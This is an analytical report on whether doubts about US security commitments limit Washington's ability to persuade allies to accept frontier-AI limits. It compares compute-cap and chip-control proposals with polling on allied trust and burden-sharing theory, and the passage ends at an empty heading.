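# Doubts about US security commitments and Washington's power to persuade allies to forgo frontier AI

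## What allies would give up and what Washington would offer

The United States has promised by treaty to help defend the other members of NATO and several states in Asia and the Pacific, including Japan and South Korea. It has often asked these treaty allies for restraint in return, especially over nuclear weapons, which several of them could have built but did not. Some AI governance researchers now propose that states also accept limits on the most capable AI systems, and they base much of the design on nuclear controls. Whether American allies would accept such limits depends partly on what Washington could offer them and partly on whether they would believe the offer.

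### The promise and the nuclear bargain

A security guarantee is a promise to help defend another state if someone attacks it. The best known is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, in which the members agree to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each member promises to assist the victim, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so each decides for itself what help to give. A government that thought a shipment of ammunition was enough could claim to have kept its promise. Washington has similar discretion under its treaties with Japan and South Korea, which commit the United States to meet the common danger in accordance with its own constitutional processes.

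An ally cannot tell from the text of a US security guarantee how much help would come. It has to judge that from the American troops stationed on its soil, past US conduct and what American leaders say in public. This is a judgment about the guarantee's credibility, which is the degree to which others believe a state will carry out its promise or threat.

A guarantee is also meant to prevent an attack. Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on an ally by threatening to respond on its behalf, with nuclear weapons if need be. This threat is hard to make believable because the protector would be risking its own cities to defend an ally's.

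The nuclear bargain rests on that threat. An ally under American protection had less need of its own bomb, and Washington expected it to renounce one, though scholars still argue over how much of the restraint resulted from the protection. The legal commitment is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology, subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It does not promise military protection, which the United States guaranteed separately. This separation matters for AI because a proposal can copy the treaty's trade of inspected technology for restraint and leave out the guarantee.

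### What forgoing frontier AI could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses the term for the models trained with the most computing power so far, which may also threaten national security. Regulators usually measure that computing power by counting the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a whole training run. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

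An ally that forgoes frontier AI agrees not to develop models at or beyond the frontier, but can still use AI and build less capable models. Such an agreement can mean several things, some of which would require an ally to give up much more than others.

In the mildest version, an ally would promise only to stay behind whoever leads in AI. Its laboratories could still train models slightly less capable than the best, adapt foreign ones and sell services built on them. The limit on its models would rise every year as the leader's improved, but the ally would never catch up.

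An absolute cap on training can be harsh. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. An ally could keep running its existing models but could not train comparable new ones. The cap would become less restrictive as methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so after two years a run at the limit could match one nine times as large today. To prevent this, they also propose restricting research.

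The third version, a ban on superintelligence, would in practice require allies to give up more than either of the others, because it includes the cap, the research restrictions and the control of chips. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ban on ASI alone would require the least of allies, since none has such an AI or could easily admit to wanting one. But nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce one, so the drafters extend the ban to everything that would "materially advance toward ASI", and they presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence.

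The bargains also differ in who else stops, which is often easy to miss in a list of prohibitions. Under the nuclear bargain, the United States kept its arsenal while its allies went without. A relative promise on AI would repeat that inequality. Under the superintelligence ban, the United States and China would stop too, so an ally would give up an ambition without falling further behind the two leaders.

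### Three proposals and what they offer

Allies would give up the least under the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which aims to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would license sales of high-end AI chips and record every resale, so that officials know where each chip is. Inspectors would check the declared stocks, and chips could report their location and shut down if moved across a forbidden border. Developers would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone with a copy can run the model. Governments would also agree to ban publication of the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

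None of this would require an ally to stay off the frontier. The last demand would affect a country whose leading developer publishes its weights, but that country could still train whatever it liked. Elsewhere in the strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to build their own chip factories, which is hard to reconcile with asking them to give up frontier AI. They also don't offer much in return. They expect states to join out of self-interest, as the United States and Russia cooperated to secure loose nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. Only their conclusion mentions a slow, jointly supervised path to superintelligence with "negotiated benefit-sharing", and it doesn't specify how the benefits would be divided.

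Belfield's proposals come closer to a bargain, because states would accept obligations in return for access to advanced chips. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without a certificate of good conduct. A new International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set the conditions and monitor compliance. To qualify, a state would have to regulate its frontier developers and track its chips. Depending on how developed domestic rules were, this could mean risk assessments before large training runs, security against theft, audits of data centres and independent tests before release.

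Certified states could buy chips in bulk and train frontier models with them, so this agreement does not ask states to give up frontier AI either. States that stayed out would fall behind, because chips go out of date within a few years and developers have to keep buying them. Belfield thinks a small group of states could make this work, because the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Several American allies would therefore enforce the scheme as well as buy chips under it. Belfield also expects a complaint familiar from the NPT, that the agreement unfairly divides the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not.

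Another institution that Belfield proposes involves renunciation, though the proposal gives this little emphasis. The United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would jointly build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models. Belfield names the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as likely members (Taiwan is a partner of Washington but has no defence treaty with it). The project is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which Washington leads and in which allies pay in and receive aircraft.

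Allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and electricity. In exchange they would get access to the resulting models, either remotely through a central system or through licensed domestic bodies that hold a copy of the weights. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions. It would probably inform or consult allies rather than give them a vote, and they could leave if they disliked the result.

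If the project went well, its members would then fold the remaining private and national efforts into it. The makers of the most advanced chips would sell them to the joint project first, and perhaps at some point to nobody else until the next generation arrived. Belfield is explicit that the members would not ban other efforts. A French or Korean laboratory could still build smaller models or build on the project's models, but it could not get the hardware to train at the frontier. Its government would have forgone an independent frontier programme without signing a promise to do so, and would hold a share in the joint project instead.

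Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, ask for far more. Besides the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, their November 2025 draft would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. States would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. They would also have to stop research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, and punish people who continued it.

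People could still legally use existing models, train anything below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone, and work on AI for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. The coalition's technical body could also grant exceptions to the training cap, such as one for self-driving vehicles.

In return, member states would mainly get permission to own monitored chips and a presumption of approval when buying more. Outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Chip-making equipment would be harder to obtain, even for members. Each state would also gain some assurance that nobody else was racing in secret, which a government would value highly if it believed the danger was real and very little otherwise.

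The governance of this scheme may be the hardest part for an American ally to accept. The United States and China would be the founding members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and others would join only if both agreed. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and approve in writing before any medium-sized training run began, so a Japanese company would need China's approval to train even a model well behind the frontier.

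The agreement would let a member sabotage or bomb AI facilities in any country, member or not, if it had credible evidence of a move toward superintelligence there. This would be a last resort after sanctions and diplomacy, though a member could act sooner in an emergency. Members would agree in advance not to treat a strike that met the conditions as aggression. Read literally, that covers a Chinese strike on a data centre in a NATO country, which is hard to reconcile with NATO's founding treaty, under which an armed attack on one member is an attack on all. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment as it left, and it could still be a target afterwards.

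### Where security guarantees come in

None of the three proposals includes a security guarantee. Scher and colleagues come closest, writing that "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure" could encourage states to join. They do not specify what kind of security, and none of the draft's fifteen articles contains a promise to defend anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues do not need such an inducement in their nonproliferation chapter because they do not ask allies to give anything up.

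Belfield discusses American protection as something Washington could threaten to withdraw. Belfield suggests that allies could try to build their own frontier project if Washington shut them out of the American one, using Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The plan's weakness is that its East Asian members rely on the United States for defence against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that support, Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves, or that Britain or France could extend nuclear protection in its place. Threatening to reduce protection unless an ally complies is alliance coercion, which Belfield does not recommend. Belfield also thinks that the possibility of a rival project still gives allies some leverage.

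The omission seems to be general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The writers borrow from inspections, export controls, deterrence theory, arms-control treaties and the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Two of the schemes Hatz describes, "Chips for Peace" and "NPT+", offer participating states a share in the benefits of AI. The review's discussion of inducements does not mention American protection of allies, which is a major part of the usual explanation for why West Germany and Japan stayed non-nuclear.

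One reason may be that protection would not replace everything an ally would lose. A bomb has one main use, and a believable guarantee can stand in for it. AI is a general-purpose technology, and several of the critics Hatz cites doubt the nuclear comparison partly for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic strength to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A promise to send troops would not raise an ally's productivity, so Washington would probably also have to offer assured access, a promise that the ally can keep using foreign models or chips.

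Security guarantees may still matter. Belfield writes that the states that make advanced chips and chip equipment already go along with American export controls on China because of a shared worry about Chinese capabilities and "the alliance politics of partnering with the USA". No treaty clause trades protection for cooperation over chips, but a government that depends on American protection will hesitate to refuse a request. If Washington asked its allies to forgo frontier AI, the guarantee would probably influence them in the same tacit way, whether or not the agreement mentioned it.

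### A bargain that Washington has not proposed

These proposals come from researchers and remain hypothetical. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

Official American policy has instead promoted AI exports to allies. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which sets out to export the whole range of American AI, from chips and models to applications and standards, to countries willing to join an American-led AI alliance, out of concern that allies who cannot buy American AI will buy from a rival. Under the plan, allies should match American export controls and not sell third countries what American firms may not, and Washington should consider tariffs and other penalties if they do. The plan contains no request that allies stop developing their own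 models.

Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to establish centralised control of AI. By the end of 2025, there was no public record of the administration asking an ally to renounce frontier AI. The June 2026 restrictions on allied access to American models are a separate matter, because restricting access does not amount to asking allies to promise never to build their own.

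## What allies doubt and how far their confidence has fallen

If Washington asked an ally to forgo frontier AI, the ally's government would have to judge how far it could trust an American promise. The public in most allied countries thinks less of the United States than it did in 2024, and some allied leaders now say openly that their countries must rely on it less. But people can mean different things when they say they no longer trust the United States, and most surveys do not distinguish between these meanings.

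### Four doubts

One concern is that the United States may intend to help but lack the weapons, because its forces are fighting elsewhere or its stocks are low. This became a practical worry after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In Maisuradze and Taylor's collection *Countdown to the NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026), Oana Lungescu of the Royal United Services Institute noted that the war had run down American stockpiles and that Washington was delaying deliveries. She expected this to make it harder for Europeans to keep buying American air defences for Ukraine.

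A president who has the means to help an ally may still choose to send very little, which the wording of NATO's Article 5 allows. Trump has even said that he might not honour the article at all (Weiss 2026, *Europe's Growing Need for Self-Reliance in Defense Will Outlast Trump*).

An ally may also believe that help would come, but only on new conditions. Trump has suggested that an ally that spends too little on defence does not deserve help. This makes the promise a conditional guarantee, which the protector says depends on the ally's payments or conduct. Even an ally that meets the conditions cannot be sure of help, because a protector that has raised its demands once can raise them again.

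Finally, an ally that has come to terms with the present administration may still be unsure about the next one. Treaties outlast presidents, but each president decides how to honour them. This doubt matters most for promises that must last for decades, as a promise made in exchange for giving up frontier AI presumably would.

The reassurance an ally needs depends on what it doubts. For example, a new factory for missile interceptors would not reassure a government that expects the next president to abandon US security commitments.

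### Snyder's alliance dilemma

Allies also worry about the help they may have to give. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that members of an alliance fear both abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment means that an ally fails to give promised help when it is needed. Entrapment means having to fight for an ally's interests that one shares only partly or not at all.

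Reducing the fear of abandonment tends to increase the fear of being drawn into a partner's war, and vice versa. A state can make abandonment less likely by committing itself more firmly, such as by hosting bases, joining its partner's operations and taking its side in disputes. But the partner then has more reason to take risks, because it expects the state to follow. If the state commits less and keeps its promises vague, it is less likely to be drawn into a war, but the partner may conclude that the alliance isn't worth much. Snyder expected the state that needed the alliance more to fear abandonment more, and therefore to concede more. In US alliances, the ally is nearly always the one that needs the alliance more.

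The war with Iran put Japan in this position within weeks. In March 2026 Washington pressed its allies to help secure the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. The Taipei Times (2026) reported two polls in which 67% and 52% of Japanese respondents opposed sending forces. Stanford APARC's *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* reported that concern about energy supplies raised support somewhat but did not overcome the opposition. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae went to Washington, where her government emphatically reaffirmed the alliance and economic cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nonetheless saw little willingness in Tokyo to join the war. Takaichi offered expressions of loyalty instead of ships, and a comfortable majority in both polls approved of how the talks had gone.

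South Korea also held back over Iran, and Trump cited its reluctance when he ordered the Pentagon to scale back the two countries' annual military exercises, as Gubbala and DeSilver (2026) describe in *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.*. President Lee Jae Myung responded by renewing his call for military independence from the United States. Holding back had lowered Seoul's risk of entrapment, but Trump's response gave it slightly more reason to fear abandonment.

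American troops in South Korea involve the same trade-off. They have traditionally reassured South Koreans by serving as a tripwire, since a North Korean invasion would run into them and Washington would then have to intervene in force. But American officials now also want those troops ready for missions beyond the Korean peninsula, as the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, points out. Their presence could therefore also involve South Korea in a war over Taiwan.

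Fear of entrapment can easily look like distrust in a poll. Caixin's *民调：83%日本民意反对自卫队武装介入台海 三成拒美军使用基地作战* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of Japanese respondents would support fighting beside American forces over Taiwan, down from 12.6% in 2024. About three in ten would refuse to let American forces fight from bases in Japan. Someone who answers this way may still trust Washington to defend Japan itself.

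### What the surveys asked

*Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest survey, by the Pew Research Center. Three others cover Europe or NATO. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) analyses a poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) compares three waves of polling for Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. Gallup's *U.S. Leadership Approval Drops Among NATO Allies* extends a series that goes back to the Bush presidency. The Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026) covers South Korea, and the University of Tokyo's *UTokyo ROLES Survey* (Goroku, Iida and colleagues, 2026) covers Japan.

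| Survey | Sample and dates | Question (shortened) | Change | Doubt it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wike and colleagues | 42,151 adults in 36 countries, February to May 2026 | How reliable is the US as a partner to your country? | Very or somewhat reliable, 2022 to 2026: Canada 83% to 35%, Germany 83% to 39%, Japan 76% to 59%, South Korea 83% to 57% | Willingness, mixed with conditions |
| Kobzová and Zerka | 19,481 adults in 15 European countries, May 2026 | Is the US an ally, a necessary partner, a rival or an adversary? | "Ally": 22% in November 2024, 11% in May 2026 | Willingness, indirectly |
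| Kommer and colleagues | 18,097 people aged 18 to 69 in the EU, March 2026 | Who is the EU's most valuable ally? | The US: 51% in September 2024, 31% in March 2026 | None directly |
| Kommer and colleagues | As above | Does your country's NATO membership protect against threats to peace? | Yes: 64% in 2024, 63% in 2026 | Ability and willingness of all NATO members together |
| Gallup | 31 NATO countries, March to October 2025 | Do you approve of US leadership? | Median approval: 35% in 2024, 21% in 2025 | None directly; it rates the sitting administration |
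| Asan Institute | 1,000 South Koreans, 7 to 11 February 2026 | How will relations with the US change? | "Improve": 70% in April 2024, 47% in March 2025, 55% in February 2026 | Persistence, loosely |
| Goroku and colleagues | 2,146 Japanese adults, online, 9 to 12 February 2026 | How likely is US military intervention if China, Russia or North Korea attacks Japan? | Most expect it; fairly stable since August 2024 | Willingness |

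Newspapers quote the Pew question most, but it is rather vague. A Canadian who calls the United States an unreliable partner may be thinking of tariffs, of Trump's talk of making Canada the 51st state, or of what would happen if Russia attacked. The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. Before the latest survey, Pew had last asked the question in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Washington led the Western response, so American standing was unusually high. In South Korea the share calling the United States reliable rose from 58% in 2021 to 83% in 2022 and is now 57%, about where it was at the start of Joe Biden's presidency. In Canada and Germany, however, the share is well below its 2021 level, having fallen from 68% to 35% in Canada and from 72% to 39% in Germany.

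Pew's yearly question about whether people view the United States favourably shows the timing of the decline more clearly. In Canada the favourable share was 54% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, according to SaskNow's *Fewer Canadians see U.S. as 'reliable' as global confidence in Washington sags* (2026). Almost all of that fall came in Trump's first year back. In South Korea, Gubbala and DeSilver report 77%, 61% and 45% for the same years, so opinion there was still worsening when Pew interviewed 1,045 people in March and early April 2026. Pew's analysts also found signs that attitudes in some countries worsened over the interview period as the war with Iran went on.

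The ECFR figure of 11% covers 15 countries, two of which, Austria and Switzerland, are neutral and have no defence treaty with the United States. Respondents there are correct not to call it an ally. Half of all respondents chose "necessary partner", which is hardly hostile, though a quarter chose "rival" or "adversary".

Kobzová and Zerka have stronger evidence from a more direct question in the same poll, about whether the United States would support the respondent's country if it were attacked. In every country polled, a majority thought it would not. This is the closest the European surveys come to measuring doubt about American willingness to help, although someone who thinks American forces are overstretched would give the same answer.

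Even so, 63% of EU citizens told Bertelsmann's pollsters that NATO membership protects them, a share that has not changed since 2024. The most likely explanation is that Europeans have lost much of their confidence in the United States but still trust the alliance because of its other members. In every country ECFR polled except Bulgaria, most people were confident that at least some European countries would come to their aid.

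Polls disagree most sharply in Japan. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun surveyed 1,899 people by post in spring 2025, and only 15% thought the United States would really protect Japan in an emergency, while 77% did not, according to Asia Business Daily's *"America First" Policy Under Trump Administration Fuels Distrust*. Less than a year later, Goroku and colleagues found that most respondents expected the United States to intervene militarily if China, Russia or North Korea attacked.

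Opinion may have recovered a little between the two surveys, but Goroku and colleagues began their series in August 2024 and describe trust in American intervention as relatively stable. The wording of the questions probably explains more of the difference. Asahi asked about sincerity in an unspecified emergency, while the Tokyo team named an attacker and asked what was likely to happen. A person can think that Washington would fight for Japan for its own reasons without caring much about the Japanese. The Tokyo survey is the better guide to confidence in the guarantee because its question is more concrete and the team has repeated it.

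The same respondents worry about entrapment. Asked to choose up to three imminent threats to Japan's security, 37.8% named getting dragged into other countries' wars, slightly more than the 34.7% who named an attack on Japan. Before the war with Iran, about half already saw the United States as a threat to some degree. By October, more than a quarter of respondents in another Japanese survey called the United States the greatest danger to world peace (Ziegler, 2026, *Immer mehr Menschen in Japan halten die USA für eine Gefahr*). Many Japanese evidently think the United States is likely both to defend them and to cause trouble.

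Few pollsters ask about ability or conditions. The closest question on ability comes from Asan, which asked South Koreans whether the United States or China would be the stronger power in ten years. They still chose the United States by 46% to 15%, but the US share had fallen by 7 points in a year.

Pew's question on whether the United States takes account of the interests of countries like the respondent's own is the best substitute for a direct measure of whether allies expect new conditions on US commitments. Someone who thinks it doesn't will not be surprised by new demands. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought it did fell from 60% to 23% in Germany, from 67% to 22% in Poland and from 50% to 27% in Japan. These numbers should be treated with caution as a measure of alliance health, because only 16% of South Koreans thought in 2007 that the United States considered their interests,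 and the alliance continued.

### One president or the country

Allies' confidence should recover when Trump leaves office if they doubt only him, but less so if they doubt the United States itself.

Past swings favour the narrower reading, that allies doubt the president of the day more than the country. Gallup's median approval of American leadership among NATO members was 45% under Barack Obama, averaged 22% in Trump's first term, rose to an average of 39% under Biden and fell to 21% in 2025. It was about as low in 2007 and 2008, under George W. Bush. Answers to Pew's question about whether Washington considers other countries' interests followed the same pattern. In Germany the share saying it did rose from 27% in 2007 to 54% in 2009, after Obama replaced Bush, and from 19% in 2018 to 51% in 2021, after Biden replaced Trump. Opinion of the country itself would not normally recover that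 quickly.

South Koreans distinguish between Trump and the United States. In the Asan poll they gave Trump 2.91 out of 10 and the United States 5.90, the highest score of the five countries rated. Support for the alliance reached a record 97.1%. However, Asan finished its interviews before the war with Iran, and Pew's later survey was the first in over 20 years in which a majority of South Koreans viewed the United States unfavourably. Even then, 84% named it as their country's most important ally.

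Most Europeans in the ECFR poll also expected relations with the United States to improve after Trump, and that expectation had barely changed in a year. Among supporters of Spain's governing Socialists, whose leader has been among Trump's loudest critics in Europe, 68% expected an improvement.

There are reasons to think they are too hopeful. Weiss reports that Jim Himes, a senior Democratic congressman, told an audience in Warsaw on 13 October 2026 that a future Democratic administration would stop the threats against Denmark and Canada. But Himes also said that Americans had realised how much they had paid to protect others and would "keep pushing the Europeans to assume more of a role". His party won both houses of Congress three weeks later. On this account, the US would still demand that Europe do more after Trump leaves office.

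American opinion has shifted too. Among Republicans, the share with a favourable view of Canada fell from 85% to 62% in the year to February 2026, according to Gallup figures in Axios' *More Americans hold dim view of allies Trump antagonizes* (2026). The share with a favourable view of Britain was 64%, 18 points below its previous low. Most Americans still like both countries, but a future Republican president would face fewer voters who object to treating them harshly. BSt Europe's *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (2026) found that a narrow majority of Americans now agree with most Europeans that Europe should go its own way.

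The swings can also support the broader doubt. American voters have elected Trump twice. An ally that expects a friendlier president in 2029 has no particular reason to expect one in 2033, and a guarantee that weakens and recovers with each election is a poor basis for giving up something permanently. Congress passed a law in 2023 to stop a president from leaving NATO without its consent, but the law doesn't oblige any president to send troops.

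### What leaders say and what governments prepare

*Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), the speech that Canada's prime minister gave to the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026, is better evidence of allies' doubts than most official statements. A head of government who criticises Washington risks retaliation, which poll respondents do not, and the risk is greater for a country that depends on the American market as heavily as Canada does.

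Mark Carney said that the world was going through a rupture, not a transition, and that the story of a rules-based order had always been partly false because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. The Lowy Institute's *A rupture, not a transition* singled out his line "When the rules no longer protect you, you must protect yourself." Carney urged middle powers, which have some weight but cannot dictate terms, to build up their own strength and work together. GPPi, a Berlin institute, criticized his argument in *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) but called it the best account a Western head of government had yet given of how such states could cope.

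The speech is mainly relevant to how long doubts about the US will last. Carney spoke of how great powers now behave, which goes beyond one president, and said the old order was not coming back. That forecast is gloomier than the one most European respondents gave ECFR. But he also called Canada's commitment to Article 5 "unwavering". Canada was hedging by keeping the alliance while building alternatives in case it fails.

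European allies are preparing to rely less on American forces. Apart from higher defence spending, the clearest change by mid-2026 was in NATO's chain of command. European officers had taken over from Americans at all three Joint Force Commands, the headquarters that would run a war in a given region. Paul Taylor, in Maisuradze and Taylor, treats this as part of a gradual handover of Europe's conventional (non-nuclear) defence. In the same collection, Torben Schütz, of the research group EDINA, expects the United States to supply only about half of NATO's combat power from 2027, or less if it cuts further.

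Schütz wants Europe to prepare a "plan B", starting with a list of scenarios in which American help is limited or does not come. The military side may be easier than agreeing on who would lead. Europeans have not settled who would coordinate operations, manage deterrence or decide whether to escalate if the United States stayed out of a war. The mutual assistance clause in the European Union's treaties obliges members to help one another against an armed attack, but another contributor, Almut Möller, describes the talks on turning it into a working system of collective defence as "nascent".

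Weiss argues for a European-run security bloc that would be "separable but not separate" from NATO, a phrase NATO ministers used in the 1990s for European-led operations that would borrow the alliance's headquarters and equipment. In Weiss's version, European commanders would normally work inside NATO but could keep going if Washington stayed out. Governments have set up some of the pieces, notably the three commands, but the bloc as a whole is still a proposal.

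Washington asked for much of this, so not all of it is evidence of distrust. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, calls the aim "NATO 3.0", in which Europeans take charge of conventional defence while the United States keeps providing nuclear protection and specialised support such as satellite intelligence. A government might take over a command either because it trusts Washington and wants to please it, or because it doesn't and wants insurance. Steps that only make sense without the Americans, such as a procedure for deciding on war in their absence, would be clearer evidence of distrust, and Europe has made the least progress on those.

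Allies are still making some expensive commitments that depend on the United States. At NATO's summit in Ankara in July 2026, they signed deals with American companies to produce or maintain American-designed missiles in Europe, including Patriot interceptors. These deals tie European defence to American technology for years. The summit declaration reaffirmed collective defence, and a review of the summit by the law firm Steptoe found that most Europeans regarded NATO as the core of their security, with no alternative in sight. In ECFR's poll, only 29% of respondents liked the idea of replacing NATO with a purely European organisation, while 28% opposed it and the rest had no firm view.

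Steptoe also judges the American contribution irreplaceable for now in areas such as intelligence and nuclear weapons. It doesn't say when that might change, but such capabilities take years to build. A European army that lost access to American satellites would need another way to spot troop movements and missile launches, and governments cannot buy satellites, or the analysts to interpret their images, in the middle of a crisis. Long-range missiles present a similar problem. The United States had planned to put conventional cruise missiles in Germany until Europeans developed their own, but Trump has dropped the plan.

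American officials still offer reassurance. In an October 2026 interview, which Euronews ran as *'We still love you'* (2026), Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, tried to calm Europeans about the withdrawal of American forces. This probably changed few minds after a year of threats over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member.

### Why opinion can fall while policy holds

Part of the answer is that allies can trust the United States less and still need it. To act on their doubts, defence ministers would have to find a replacement, which survey respondents don't have to do. A columnist in The Korea Times argues that no other country could give South Korea the same combination of nuclear protection, intelligence, missile defence and naval power. The share of EU citizens naming the United States as the EU's most valuable ally fell by 20 points, but it still came first, ahead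 of Britain (24%), Canada (13%) and China (9%), and neither Britain nor Canada could take over the American role. A government in this position may trust Washington less every year and still act much as it did before.

Policy also moves more slowly than opinion. The fall in Bertelsmann's polling took 18 months, while NATO members gave themselves until 2035 to reach their new spending target. A government that lost confidence in the United States in early 2025 would still have an American-built air force and depend on American intelligence today. Unchanged policy in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that governments remain confident.

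Their public statements are not much better as evidence. Schütz complains that anyone who proposes a more European NATO is soon told that it will scare off the Americans or cause the withdrawal it is meant to guard against. Officials who believe this have good reason to keep their doubts private. Before the Ankara summit, Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, explained how good the Trump administration had been for the alliance. He may believe it, but it was also his job to keep Trump engaged, and he would have said much the same either way. Polls probably exaggerate the loss of confidence in the guarantee because they also measure dislike of Trump, while official statements understate it.

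Voters seldom press their governments to act on doubts about the United States. In one March poll, two-thirds of Japanese respondents opposed sending forces to Hormuz, and 71% approved of Takaichi's cabinet. They seem to have wanted a prime minister who would stay out of the war and on good terms with Washington, and Takaichi did both. In Europe, many people have no firm view on replacing NATO, which leaves governments free to keep relying on it.

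Many governments may also be waiting for Trump's term to end in January 2029. If relations improve after that, as most Europeans expect, an ally that broke with Washington now would have given up a valuable relationship over a temporary dispute. But while they wait, Steptoe expects NATO members to be unable to plan with any certainty for at least three years, just as they commit record sums to weapons that will be in service for decades. It thinks this could push them towards domestic or European suppliers, in technology as well as in defence.

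## Burden-sharing and conditions on American protection

NATO members are committing record sums to defence, partly because Washington told them to, and most have raised their budgets sharply since 2025. Defence spending gives the clearest evidence of what an ally receives for doing what the United States asks, because both sides publish figures and have agreed on a deadline. American officials have praised the allies for spending more. But Washington has also cut the forces it pledges to NATO and demanded help in a war that the treaty does not cover, and the US president still avoids saying plainly that he would fight for the allies.

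### Sharing a burden and shifting it

Burden-sharing is how allies divide the cost of common defence. If Germany buys more ammunition while the United States keeps its forces in Europe unchanged, Germany bears more of the cost and the alliance is stronger.

Burden-shifting means the protector does less and expects its allies to make up the difference. If Washington takes eight destroyers out of NATO's plans and Europeans supply eight of their own, Europe's share of the cost rises, but the alliance has no more ships than before.

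A conditional guarantee differs from burden-sharing because it changes the promise itself. American officials seldom distinguish between the two. A finance minister who raises the defence budget at Washington's request may be strengthening the alliance or paying for an American departure.

Behind the demands is the complaint that allies free-ride, enjoying protection that someone else pays for. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser gave this argument its standard form in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), which treats deterrence as a public good. An American division that discourages Moscow from attacking protects Belgium whether or not Belgium paid for it, and protecting Belgium leaves no less protection for Denmark. Each government therefore stops buying defence when another dollar of it would bring that government less than a dollar's benefit, and ignores the benefit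 to its allies.

Suppose a division costs $1 billion a year, and the safety it provides is worth $1.5 billion to the United States and $100 million to each of twelve small allies. The United States buys it and the allies pay nothing. A second division would add less safety, worth $700 million to the United States and $50 million to each ally. Together the thirteen countries value it at $1.3 billion, more than it costs, but no single country would buy it. The largest member therefore pays for all of the alliance's defence, and the alliance still has less than its members would benefit from buying together.

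Olson and Zeckhauser found that richer NATO members tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence in 1964. In their argument, the small allies are responding sensibly to their situation, so scolding them should achieve little. They would spend more if they came to doubt that the Americans would keep protecting them. The theory therefore suggests that a protector can reduce free-riding by making its promise less certain, but this conflicts with its need for allies to believe the promise.

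American leaders complained about burden-sharing long before Trump. *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, a speech to NATO defence ministers in February 2026, cites quarrels over it under Johnson, Nixon, Carter and Reagan, and Eisenhower's view that NATO's success depended on allies leading their own defence. Congress has also considered making protection conditional. In 1984 Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, proposed withdrawing up to 90,000 troops from Europe over three years unless allies raised their spending as they had promised. The Senate rejected the proposal 55 to 41.

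Many analysts who dislike Trump's methods accept his basic complaint that allies spend too little on defense, because the figures supported it for so long. In 2014, when NATO members agreed to aim to spend 2% of GDP on defense, only the United States, Britain and Greece were spending that much.

There are good objections to treating the theory as a full account of the alliance. Todd Sandler and other economists pointed out that military spending also buys things that only the spender enjoys, such as disaster relief or control of its own coast, so allies have some reason to pay even when a protector is generous. American spending also buys bases and influence for the United States. And some allies have contributed to the bargain in ways that defence budgets don't record, such as choosing not to build nuclear weapons when they could have.

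### From 2% to 5%

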